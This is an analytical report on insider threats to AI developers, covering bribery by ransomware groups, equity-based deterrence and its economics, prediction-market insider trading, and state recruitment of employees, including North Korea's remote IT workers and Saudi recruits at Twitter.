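The Tesla approach took weeks and a transatlantic flight. In July 2025, a stranger using the name Syndicate made a similar offer by text message to Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent. According to Tidy's *'You'll never need to work again'*, Syndicate first offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his computer, then soon raised the offer to 25% and suggested that the ransom could be in the tens of millions.

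The stranger claimed to recruit insiders for Medusa, a ransomware service that other criminals can sign up to use. They offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, as a guaranteed minimum. Tidy had consulted a senior editor and was playing along to see how these deals worked.

After three days, the recruiter lost patience. Login prompts began appearing on Tidy's phone every minute or so, meant to get him to approve one by mistake or just to make them stop. He called the BBC's security team, which disconnected him from all its systems. The recruiter apologised, repeated the offer and disappeared a few days later.

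Refusing or delaying doesn't necessarily end the danger, because a group can try to bribe an employee and then try to trick the same person two days later. Tidy never agreed to help, but he would have become an unwitting insider if he had pressed the wrong button.

The recruiter wrongly assumed that Tidy had high-level access to BBC systems, and Tidy suspected that they had mistaken him for a security or IT employee. The recruiter named two companies where insiders had supposedly helped Medusa, but nobody has shown that this was true, or even that the recruiter belonged to the group.

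### Support staff who took the money

In May 2025, Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, announced that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer records. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the theft affected tens of thousands of customers and was the biggest security incident in Coinbase's history.

The agents had no access to customers' money. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals got no passwords, private keys or funds. They wanted the records so they could pose convincingly as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused, promised to reimburse customers who were tricked, and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

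Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase estimated the incident would cost between $180 million and $400 million, at least nine times the ransom. In December 2025 its chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

Tidy mentions another case in which an employee apparently accepted an offer. In 2025, police in Brazil arrested an IT worker on suspicion of selling his login details to hackers. The police said the sale led to a $100 million loss for the banking victim.

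Support and outsourced staff are attractive to extortion groups because their jobs require them to open customers' accounts. An agent who looks up 60 customers a day for work can look up a few more without standing out. Many of these staff work for a contractor in another country, so the company whose data they handle may know little about them and may find it harder to investigate them. Low pay probably matters too, although this is an inference from the kind of work and the Coinbase case does not prove it.

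### How the offers compare with pay

The targets' salaries aren't public, so the comparison in the table uses guesses of $100,000 a year each for the Tesla employee and the BBC reporter, $150,000 for the insider at the security company CrowdStrike, and $6,000 for an outsourced support agent.

| Target | Offer | Offer as a multiple of assumed pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla employee | $500,000, later $1 million | 5 years, later 10 | Reported it; recruiter convicted |
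| BBC reporter | $55,000 guaranteed, or 25% of the ransom | About half a year guaranteed; 50 years if the ransom were $20 million | Did not accept |
| CrowdStrike insider | $25,000, according to the hackers | 2 months | Shared screenshots; dismissed |
| Coinbase support agents | Bribes of unclear size | Unknown | Copied customer records |

The largest offers in the table failed and a fairly small one got results, but this doesn't show that small bribes work better. The jobs were different, and a table like this leaves out people who accept a large bribe and never get caught.

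The percentages in the offers are also misleading. A quarter of a $20 million ransom is $5 million, but if the chance of receiving it is 2%, the offer is worth only $100,000 on average. An employee who accepts could lose their career and go to prison. Criminals can also threaten to expose someone who has helped them once. When Kriuchkov asked the Tesla employee what would stop him from taking an advance and doing nothing, the employee replied that the group would surely find some leverage over him.

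Pay matters most for the lowest-paid employees. A bribe worth six months' salary would be $3,000 for the support agent in the table and $75,000 for the CrowdStrike insider. If both can open the same customer records, a criminal has little reason to approach the higher-paid one.

### Are the advertisements real?

Some groups recruit in public. LAPSUS$, which was active from December 2021 to March 2022, used its open Telegram channel to seek employees who would sell access to their employers' systems. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that the channel had more than 40,000 followers. The government review found that the group paid up to $20,000 a week for access to a telecoms company's systems, which it could use to take over customers' phone numbers. It isn't clear how much of this money went to employees.

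In 2021, the ransomware group LockBit put a recruitment notice on the screens of computers it had already locked, offering millions of dollars for access to company networks. LockBit already had access to the victim's network, so the victim's employees had little left to offer. The notice may have been meant for outside IT consultants called in to repair the damage, who often have access to other companies' networks too. There is little public evidence that anyone accepted.

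In November 2025, a group calling itself Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, apparently a merger of three older gangs, advertised for insiders on Telegram. It offered them a share of any ransom, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). According to ZeroFox's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Announce Return* (2025), the group mainly wanted insiders at telecoms companies, large software and games companies, call centres and server hosting companies. It ruled out companies with revenue below $500 million, healthcare workers, and organisations in Russia, China, North Korea and Belarus.

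The November advertisement spread just as news broke that CrowdStrike had dismissed an insider the month before for sharing pictures of his screen with the same group. The advertisement came too late to have recruited him, though the group had advertised before. Arghire reports in *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach* that it isn't clear whether he was an employee, a contractor or someone else with authorised access. The hackers said the deal was for $25,000, but accounts differ on whether they had paid it or only agreed to. CrowdStrike said nobody had compromised its systems.

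The hackers first presented the screenshots as proof that they had broken into CrowdStrike through one of its suppliers. For a group that depends on its reputation, a picture that looks like evidence of a break-in can be worth paying for even if it leads to nothing further. According to Unit 42 (2025), the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the group then posted a message to reassure potential insiders worried by the dismissal. The same channel also carried a threat to lock down all of New York State, so not everything posted there can be taken literally.

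Answering such an advertisement would also be risky. One of the channel's three administrators was a 15-year-old in Jordan who told KrebsOnSecurity that he had been talking to law enforcement since at least June. KrebsOnSecurity couldn't verify this, but an employee who replied might have been writing to a police informant.

The advertisements are probably both recruitment and publicity. Posting one costs almost nothing, so a single useful reply from 40,000 readers would justify it, and it attracts attention even if nobody replies. The LAPSUS$ review is the best evidence that such groups use insiders. But the number of advertisements is a poor measure of the number of bribed employees, and the security companies that count them have a commercial interest in the threat appearing large.

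Verizon's 2026 figures suggest that successful bribery is uncommon. If the cases with an unknown motive resemble the rest, misuse for financial gain made up only about 1% of breaches, and some of the employees responsible were surely stealing for themselves. The true share is higher if bribed employees often go unnoticed, since an attack with a sold password can look like one with a stolen password.

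### What extortionists might want from an AI developer

None of these cases involved an AI developer, and none of the six AI cases described earlier involved a criminal gang recruiting staff. This is only weak evidence that gangs don't try to recruit at AI labs, because an employee who ignores a recruitment message may never mention it, and a company that learns of one has little reason to disclose it. The November 2025 criteria would have covered the largest AI developers, which are software companies with revenue far above $500 million.

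Judging from how ransomware and extortion groups behave elsewhere, customer data is probably the most useful thing for them to steal. People and businesses tell chatbots things they wouldn't want published, so a threat to release their conversations would put immediate pressure on the company. The files are also much smaller than model weights, and criminals already know how to make money from personal data.

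Source code has been a target before. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the leader of LAPSUS$ was obsessed with stealing and leaking the source code of large technology companies. The government review also said that the group sometimes seemed to want only attention, according to Tech Newsday's *Ditch SMS-based MFA, urges board investigating Lapsus$ gang's successful attacks* (2023). But threatening to leak code may not give extortionists much leverage. Anthropic continued to sell Claude Code after leaking its source code, so a developer might reasonably decide not to pay.

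A gang could demand a much larger ransom for model weights because publishing them would permanently end the developer's exclusive control of the model. But weights are harder to steal, and a developer that paid could not check that the thieves had deleted every copy. The thieves could still sell one to a foreign company. A gang that wants money quickly might find it simpler to lock the computers that train the models, since each day of delay is expensive and nobody has to move terabytes of data.

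Which employees a gang targets probably depends on its goal. A gang after customer data would look for support agents, including those at contractors. One that wanted to spread through the company's systems would prefer IT staff who can reset passwords or grant permissions. Only a gang trying to steal weights would need one of the few administrators who run the servers that hold them. But gangs may not know who these people are. The BBC case suggests that they sometimes guess from a job title, so a well-known researcher with no access to the weights could easily receive an offer by mistake.

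Better AI hacking tools would reduce gangs' need to bribe employees, unless developers first use the same tools to fix security flaws in their own systems. If they do, a willing employee may become one of the few ways left to get in.

A lab can make bribery less attractive by making offers easy to report. Kriuchkov's plan failed because one employee reported it to his security office and the company took him seriously. Staff are more likely to report an offer if they know whom to call and don't expect to become suspects themselves. This applies to a contractor's support agents as much as to the lab's own engineers.

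## Do high pay and equity deter theft by AI staff?

A $25,000 bribe means little to an engineer whose shares are worth millions, so high pay probably protects AI labs from many of the offers criminals make. It does much less to deter someone who is about to join a rival, has already sold her shares or doesn't want money. Shares deter theft mainly while employees would lose them if fired. At Anthropic, this deterrent began to weaken on 19 November 2026, when the company's shares started trading on the stock market.

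### What frontier labs pay

Salaries at the leading labs are high, but shares make up most of the wealth. OpenAI pays more than $500,000 a year in technical roles, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of recording OpenAI's meetings, reportedly had a $385,000 salary and a $2.2 million share grant. The salary of Anthropic's chief executive was about $654,000 in 2025, less than 4% of his $17.96 million total package, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

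Support staff also get equity. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) describes a job Anthropic advertised in May 2024 that involved managing calendars and expense claims. The job paid between $140,000 and $190,000, and the advertisement described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, its outstanding share options and stock awards were worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. People who joined early hold far more than recent hires, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in shares they fully owned. CNN estimated that about 5,100 employees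 had more than $1 million, according to *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. Sacra left out shares that staff had not yet earned, which probably explains part of the gap. Both figures come from models, since Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose what ordinary employees hold.

Until a company goes public, its staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) gives the terms of OpenAI's three recent sales. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cover Anthropic's sales.

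| Company and date | Total sold | Price | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | Company valued at $157 billion | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Company valued at $61.5 billion | Two years' service; a fifth of a person's shares, up to $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Company valued at $500 billion | Two years' wait; up to $30 million each |
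| Anthropic, April 2026 | About $4.7 billion | $25.91 a share | Selected shareholders, including staff |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | Company valued at $852 billion | Current and former staff |

More than 600 people took part in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale and received an average of about $11 million each. Around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

Rivals have offered similar sums to staff who switch. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that offers of that size were for a small number of senior roles. Neither man was neutral, since Altman wanted to keep his staff and Meta had its own employees to placate.

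By 2026 a rival also had to make up for the shares a recruit would leave behind. Anthropic's staff held stock awards for 1.03 billion shares they had not yet earned, worth about $16 million per employee at $83 a share.

### How shares tie staff to a company

Employees earn their shares gradually, a process called vesting. Anthropic's chief financial officer, for example, received 14 million options in 2024. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. If he left after two years, he would lose the half that hadn't vested.

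Most of Anthropic's newer stock awards vest over four years, but only if the company goes public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Until November 2026, someone who had worked at Anthropic for three years could not count on receiving any of these shares.

Even vested shares in a private company tie staff to it, because the company decides who may sell and when. The tie weakens as staff sell their shares, and by June 2026 those at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Rising share prices strengthen the tie. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put OpenAI's value in November almost 50% above its value in August's sale, so staff who kept their shares had more to lose.

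OpenAI once had more leverage over former employees. In May 2024 a journalist reported that its exit agreement barred them from criticising the company for life, and that anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. After the report, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Former staff still had to keep the company's secrets, but no longer under threat of losing their equity.

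Anthropic's listing allows its staff to reduce their financial stake in the company in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. The seven co-founders must keep most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

### When does theft pay?

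The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from obeying the law. Suppose an employee gains B from a theft, but only if nobody catches her. If someone does, she loses L, which includes her job, her shares and any legal penalty. The chance of getting caught is p. Theft pays on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

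(1 − p) × B > p × L

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the smallest reward that would make the theft worthwhile:

B > pL ÷ (1 − p)

An employee with $5 million to lose and a 30% chance of getting caught would need more than about $2.1 million to make theft worthwhile. If the chance is only 5%, about $263,000 is enough.

| Loss if caught | Reward needed at p = 0.05 | Reward needed at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
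| $500,000 | $26,000 | $214,000 |
| $5 million | $263,000 | $2.1 million |
| $50 million | $2.6 million | $21 million |

Criminals first offered the Tesla employee $500,000. That sum would tempt someone with $5 million to lose if she thought the chance of getting caught was 5%, but not if she thought it was 30%. Raising the chance she perceives from 5% to 30% through better detection has the same effect as raising her potential loss about eightfold. A lab could buy a great deal of monitoring for what it would cost to give every engineer eight times as many shares.

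Deterrence depends on how likely thieves think they are to get caught. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for almost a year without anyone stopping him, and he may well have concluded that the risk was small. Reviews of deterrence research, such as Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), generally find that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment.

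The formula also leaves out how much the money would matter to the person receiving it. Two million dollars would change the life of someone with $100,000 in savings but make little difference to someone with $40 million, so rich employees are probably harder to bribe than the table suggests.

### The sums change when someone is leaving

An employee who resigns loses her unvested shares whether or not she steals anything, so those shares can't deter her from taking files when she leaves. Suppose an engineer would lose $5 million if her company caught her stealing: $4 million in unvested shares and $1 million in legal costs and lost pay. Once she has decided to leave, only the $1 million still depends on whether she steals. At a 30% chance of detection, the reward that would make theft worth the risk falls from $2.1 million to about $430,000.

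This is a serious weakness because many known thefts happen around a job change. Unvested shares still help by persuading people to stay. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private shares, told CNN that turnover at Anthropic had been very low because staff knew what leaving would cost them.

Selling shares also reduces what an employee stands to lose, because the company can't take back the cash, although it can sue for damages. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li sold about $7 million of its stock before he left. If so, he had much less at stake in the company by the end. Criminal penalties may not make up for the weaker deterrent either, as Ding's sentence of just under a year suggests.

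The reward for stealing can also be a new job, with no separate payment for the files. Google paid Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on its self-driving cars, about $120 million, more than almost any AI employee earns. He still downloaded thousands of Google's files before leaving in January 2016 to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that year for a reported $680 million. He later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft.

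His case is unusual, though, because most people who change labs don't need to steal. A rival offering an engineer $20 million wants her skill, and she gets the money without taking any files. Theft would gain her only the extra success the files would bring. Very large offers may therefore make stealing less tempting for the best-known researchers, but not for someone who needs the files to look impressive.

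### What pay can't buy

Studies of pay and theft mostly concern shops and factories, where researchers can measure missing stock. In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?* (2012), Chen and Sandino found less employee theft at convenience stores whose workers earned more than comparable workers nearby. The difference remained after they controlled for each store's staff, supervision and neighbourhood. Better-paid workers also seemed less likely to collude in stealing, which matters for a lab that relies on two people to approve each transfer.

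Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) suggests that fairness matters as well as the amount of pay. The experiment compared three factories belonging to one company, two of which cut pay by 15% for ten weeks. Managers at one gave a full and sympathetic explanation for the cut, while managers at the other said very little. Theft rose at both compared with the third factory, but it rose much more where managers had explained little, and it fell again once the company restored full pay.

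Shop assistants and factory workers stole goods worth small amounts, and most were far poorer than AI engineers, so the size of these effects probably doesn't carry over. The effect of unfair treatment might. AI labs have created enormous differences in wealth between people doing similar work. Take two employees who each received options on $200,000 of Anthropic shares, one in 2024 at $1.30 a share and the other at the April 2026 price of $25.91:

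$200,000 ÷ $1.30 × ($83 − $1.30) ≈ $12.6 million

$200,000 ÷ $25.91 × ($83 − $25.91) ≈ $441,000

The first gains nearly 29 times as much as the second. Benson told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should do better than people who joined in very senior ones just before the listing. A senior engineer who manages a much richer junior colleague could easily feel underpaid on $500,000 a year. Nobody has shown that such gaps lead to theft at AI companies. Someone who accepted the terms a few months ago may think the early staff took a bigger risk.

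High pay deters people with strong beliefs even less. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement although he thought refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. He stole nothing, and he was within his rights to refuse. But his choice is good evidence that some AI staff will give up large sums of money for a principle, and a few of them might leak documents for the same reason.

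High pay and equity also fail to deter theft when an employee is coerced. If her brother will be imprisoned abroad unless she cooperates, no realistic equity grant would outweigh that threat. Some leaks have no obvious reward. Mint reports that a Google engineer in India photographed internal information about a coming phone chip, moved to the United States for a doctorate and then posted details on social media. A Texas judge ordered him to delete the material and stop publishing Google's secrets.

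### Moving between labs in California

Most American frontier labs are headquartered in California, where courts refuse to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor after they leave. Since 2024 it has also been illegal for employers there to put such a clause in most employment contracts. Courts in some other states can block a move if the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee is bound to use what she knows, but California courts reject that argument. Employers elsewhere have more freedom to restrict moves. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some of its British staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

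Researchers sometimes leave an AI developer as a group. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and in June 2025 Meta hired three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office. A group poses a greater risk to secrets than the same number of people who haven't worked together, because each member may remember a different part of a method and together they could rebuild it without copying a file.

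Even if a lab can't stop people from leaving, it can sue over what they take. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber in 2017 over the files Levandowski had downloaded. Uber settled during the trial a year later, giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski received an 18-month prison sentence in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

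Waymo had logs of the downloads and could show that Uber had bought a company from the man who downloaded the files. An ordinary hire leaves much less evidence, as xAI found when a judge dismissed its first complaint against OpenAI. A rival that benefits from a stolen method may therefore face little risk.

xAI used evidence of copying to persuade a judge to keep Li temporarily off generative AI work at OpenAI, which a non-compete clause could not have done in California. California labs therefore have a strong reason to check the recent downloads of anyone who resigns. A departing employee who knows this can expect a higher chance of being caught just when her unvested shares stop deterring her.

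California's approach disadvantages individual labs, but it lets an unhappy researcher leave without a dispute. If she had to wait a year before working again, she might stay and grow resentful, or take files to make up for the lost time.

### Betting on unreleased news

An insider can also make money from a secret without giving it to anyone. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, for example if a company releases an AI model by a given date. An employee who knows the release date can buy the winning contract.

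OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using its confidential information on prediction markets. The company did not name the person or describe the trades. Around the same time, the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as possible insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that one cluster of 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. Another account made about $16,000 by betting that Altman would return after the board removed him in 2023.

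These patterns are suspicious, but they don't prove that 60 employees were cheating. One person can open many accounts, and the company's method relied on signs such as account age and bet size, which a lucky outsider could also match. If an employee did make the $16,000 bet, it was a very poor risk for someone with OpenAI shares, and he either thought nobody would trace it or didn't work out how much he could lose.

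In the largest known case at an AI developer, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in May 2026 accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, of using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). He allegedly looked up which people would top Google's list of the year's searches and bet on them before the company published it. Google said he had used a tool open to all its employees (WCBI, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*). Limiting access to the company's most sensitive systems would therefore not have prevented the alleged bets.

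In September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges. His defence is that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The law is still unsettled. According to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), a judge in a separate case about a soldier's bets on Venezuela refused in October to dismiss the charges, but left it for trial whether such contracts are "swaps", the financial products that the commodities fraud law covers.

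Betting on a launch date harms a lab less than stealing a training method does, but a bet can still leak information, because rivals can watch the odds move and infer that a release is close. The employee also learns that inside information can make them money, which may make a larger offer easier to accept.

Anthropic's listing has added a more familiar temptation, which is for staff to trade the company's shares on what they know. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the first two selling opportunities, most employees will have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date of their sales in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior executives. The policy should also let Anthropic's leaders discuss sensitive business information more freely with staff, so more people will learn the company's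 secrets even as it makes trading its shares on them harder. The plans cover only sales of Anthropic's own shares. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check that their confidentiality and trading rules also cover prediction markets.

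## Do states place agents in companies or recruit people already there?

States do both, but they seem to mainly recruit existing employees when a company is hard to get into. North Korea is the big exception, having placed large numbers of remote IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, though mostly to earn wages rather than to steal secrets.

Unlike most criminal gangs and rival companies, a state can wait years for a result, offer an engineer a career as well as cash, and threaten relatives who live on its territory. High pay therefore protects a lab less against a state than against a gang.

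### Four ways to gain an insider

A state can place an agent in a company, recruit an existing employee, or coerce one by threatening her or her family. It can also reward people who come forward on their own, for instance by funding a new company, without telling anyone to steal.

Nobody publishes what these operations cost, so the table gives only a rough judgement for a selective employer such as an AI lab.

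| Method | Cost to the state | Delay | Control over the insider | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an agent | High, because most candidates fail | Years | High at first, but may fade | Low if the agent's identity is real, higher if it is false |
| Recruiting an employee | Moderate: an officer's time, travel and payments | Weeks to years | Moderate | High during the approach, because the employee may report it |
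| Threatening an employee | Low in money | Probably weeks or months | Strong but grudging | High if the employee can safely ask for help |
| Rewarding volunteers | Low, because the state can wait to see what they bring | Unpredictable | Very low | Low for the state, high for the volunteer |

Coercion is the least publicly documented of the four. In *Nowhere Feels Safe* (2020), Amnesty International described Chinese officials threatening the relatives of Uyghurs abroad, in some cases to make those Uyghurs inform on other exiles. This shows that the method exists, but the officials wanted information about people rather than company secrets. Among the American spies in Herbig's study, coercion almost disappeared as a motive after 1980.

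Employees who give in to threats may be hard to find, since they have good reason to keep quiet. But someone on trial for stealing secrets has a strong incentive to say that a foreign government forced her to do it, and few defendants in company cases seem to have said so. That is some evidence that coercion is uncommon among people who get caught, although a defendant might stay silent to protect her family.

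### Why placing an agent is slow

Suppose a state sends 20 well-qualified candidates to apply to one AI lab. Each has a 5% chance of getting a job, and each person hired has a 20% chance of reaching sensitive access. The expected number of useful agents is:

20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2

The state would need about 100 candidates to expect one useful agent. With 20, the chance of getting at least one is only about 18%:

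1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Each candidate also takes years to prepare. A researcher applying to a leading lab usually needs a good degree and published work or engineering experience, and has to discuss that work convincingly with experts. After joining, she may wait another year or two before she gets access to anything important. By then she may have made friends at the lab and hold shares worth millions, and she may decide to keep the job rather than spy.

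The numbers improve if the state doesn't care which lab hires its candidates. If each applies to ten labs, and the labs decide independently, the chance that at least one makes an offer rises to about 40%:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The 20 candidates would then yield 1.6 useful agents on average. But real labs look for similar qualities, so a candidate who fails at one will probably fail at others.

A state can avoid most of this waste by approaching people a lab has already hired and given access. If one approach in ten succeeds, two approaches would produce as many agents on average as the original 20 candidates, and would take months instead of years. But nine people in ten would refuse, and any of them might tell the lab.

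### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has made placement easier by applying for ordinary remote jobs in very large numbers. Its IT workers use stolen or invented identities and often live in China. Paid helpers in the United States keep the company laptops in their homes, known as laptop farms, so that the workers appear to be in the country.

The employer pays for the operation. In April 2026 two American organisers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received prison sentences of nine years and nearly eight years. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, they and others used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 US companies. The scheme brought in over $5 million, of which the six American helpers received nearly $700,000, or about 14%. The companies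 also had at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other losses.

The whole programme is much bigger, with revenue of nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. At an average salary of $100,000, that would be about 8,000 full-time jobs, although the true average isn't known and one worker can hold several jobs. The North Korean government keeps an estimated 85–90% of what the workers generate, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

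In September 2026 FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. In October the Justice Department announced the searches and two arrests in a related case, and said that North Koreans had got jobs at more than 70 US companies. The scheme has spread well beyond America. Later that month, South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case, a worker hired by a private company for development work, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026).

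Wages are the main aim, but not the only one. In a joint July 2026 alert published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, 11 countries called the workers an insider threat and listed theft of data and cryptocurrency among their activities. The US Department of Justice reports that workers stole more than $900,000 in virtual currency at a blockchain company in Atlanta. Some workers have threatened to leak company data after losing their jobs, and the FBI has also recorded death threats against former managers and their families.

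The case closest to AI involved a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone in the Wangs' scheme used one of its laptops from abroad to take technical files, some of which were covered by US export controls on military technology. The contractor wasn't a frontier lab, and prosecutors didn't say the thief took any model weights.

The best evidence on AI companies in general comes from Okta, which sells software for managing logins. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, linked about 130 false identities used by North Korean workers to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies. Interviews at AI-focused organisations had increased markedly since mid-2023. They think the workers were probably taking advantage of a hiring boom rather than targeting AI. They don't identify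 any AI company that hired one, and they withhold some of their methods to avoid tipping off the workers, so outsiders can't check the figures.

At most 10% of these candidates got a follow-up interview, but each identity averaged 50 first interviews, so it could expect up to about five follow-ups. According to ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*, some workers send as many as 60 applications a day.

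### When the trained people are already in the field

A US attorney quoted by the US Department of Justice said that North Korea had trained and deployed thousands of operatives to blend into the global digital workforce. A state in this position has already paid for the training and doesn't need to choose a target company in advance. It can wait to see where its workers are hired, then give one of them a new task.

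This could shorten the delay from years to days. Conant and Tilley see early signs that North Korea is already using the jobs for deliberate data theft and extortion, and warn that its espionage and ransomware units could do much more of it. A worker could spend a year fixing a company's website, with the company seeing only good work, and then suddenly start copying its source code.

Bulk placement has limits. The workers mostly get remote software jobs, while a lab can require people in its most sensitive jobs to work on site. Thousands of false applicants are also much easier to detect than one careful spy with a genuine doctorate. The security company CrowdStrike attributes 47% of state-backed activity against technology firms from April 2025 to May 2026 to the group behind these hires, according to NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Linked To Nearly Half Of US Tech Sector Intrusions*. That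 figure covers only what CrowdStrike detected, so it may undercount careful spies and doesn't show that North Korea is the biggest danger to a lab's research.

The scheme also makes older statistics on insiders less useful. CPNI's 2013 study found that 6% of insiders were placed agents. That share would be much higher today if every North Korean hired under a false identity counted as an insider incident, but most of the increase would be wage fraud.

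### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

The Saudi government wanted to know who was behind anonymous Twitter accounts that criticised it, and two Twitter employees could look up that information. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer. Both had joined the company before they were allegedly recruited.

Recruiting the two Twitter employees was fairly cheap and quick. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. According to the criminal complaint, Alzabarah met a Saudi official in Washington in May 2015 and began looking up users' data within a week of returning to California. Over six months he allegedly viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts, although his job gave him no reason to. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help locate a user, according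 to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023).

Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has never stood trial, so the claims about him remain allegations. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. His later appeal to the Supreme Court concerned only where prosecutors could try him for falsifying a record.

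The Twitter employees may have helped the Saudi government identify a critic it later imprisoned. In 2021 a Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who had mocked the government from an anonymous account, to 20 years in prison. His family blamed the employees in a 2023 lawsuit, but when it was filed, nobody had established how the government identified him.

For AI labs, this case is a better warning about user data than about research. A chatbot company holds private conversations that a government might want to read, and an employee who can look up a particular user's conversations may be more useful to that government than one who can copy a model. The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI also involve contact with Saudi officials or royals, but nobody has proven that the Saudi state was involved.

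### Xu Yanjun and the GE Aviation engineer

Xu Yanjun was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency. He wanted technology for the composite fan blades in GE Aviation's jet engines. In March 2017 a Chinese university invited one of the company's engineers to give a talk. The engineer, who was born in China, travelled there about two months later. His hosts paid his travel costs and a fee, and introduced him to Xu, who used a false name.

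An expert can accept an invitation like this without feeling that he has done anything wrong. Xu waited until January 2018, ten months after the first contact, to ask for details of GE's specifications and design process. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. With GE's approval, he sent Xu a harmless document marked as confidential. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and arranged to meet him in Europe.

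Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting in April 2018. A US jury convicted him in 2021 of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft, and he received a 20-year sentence. The United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

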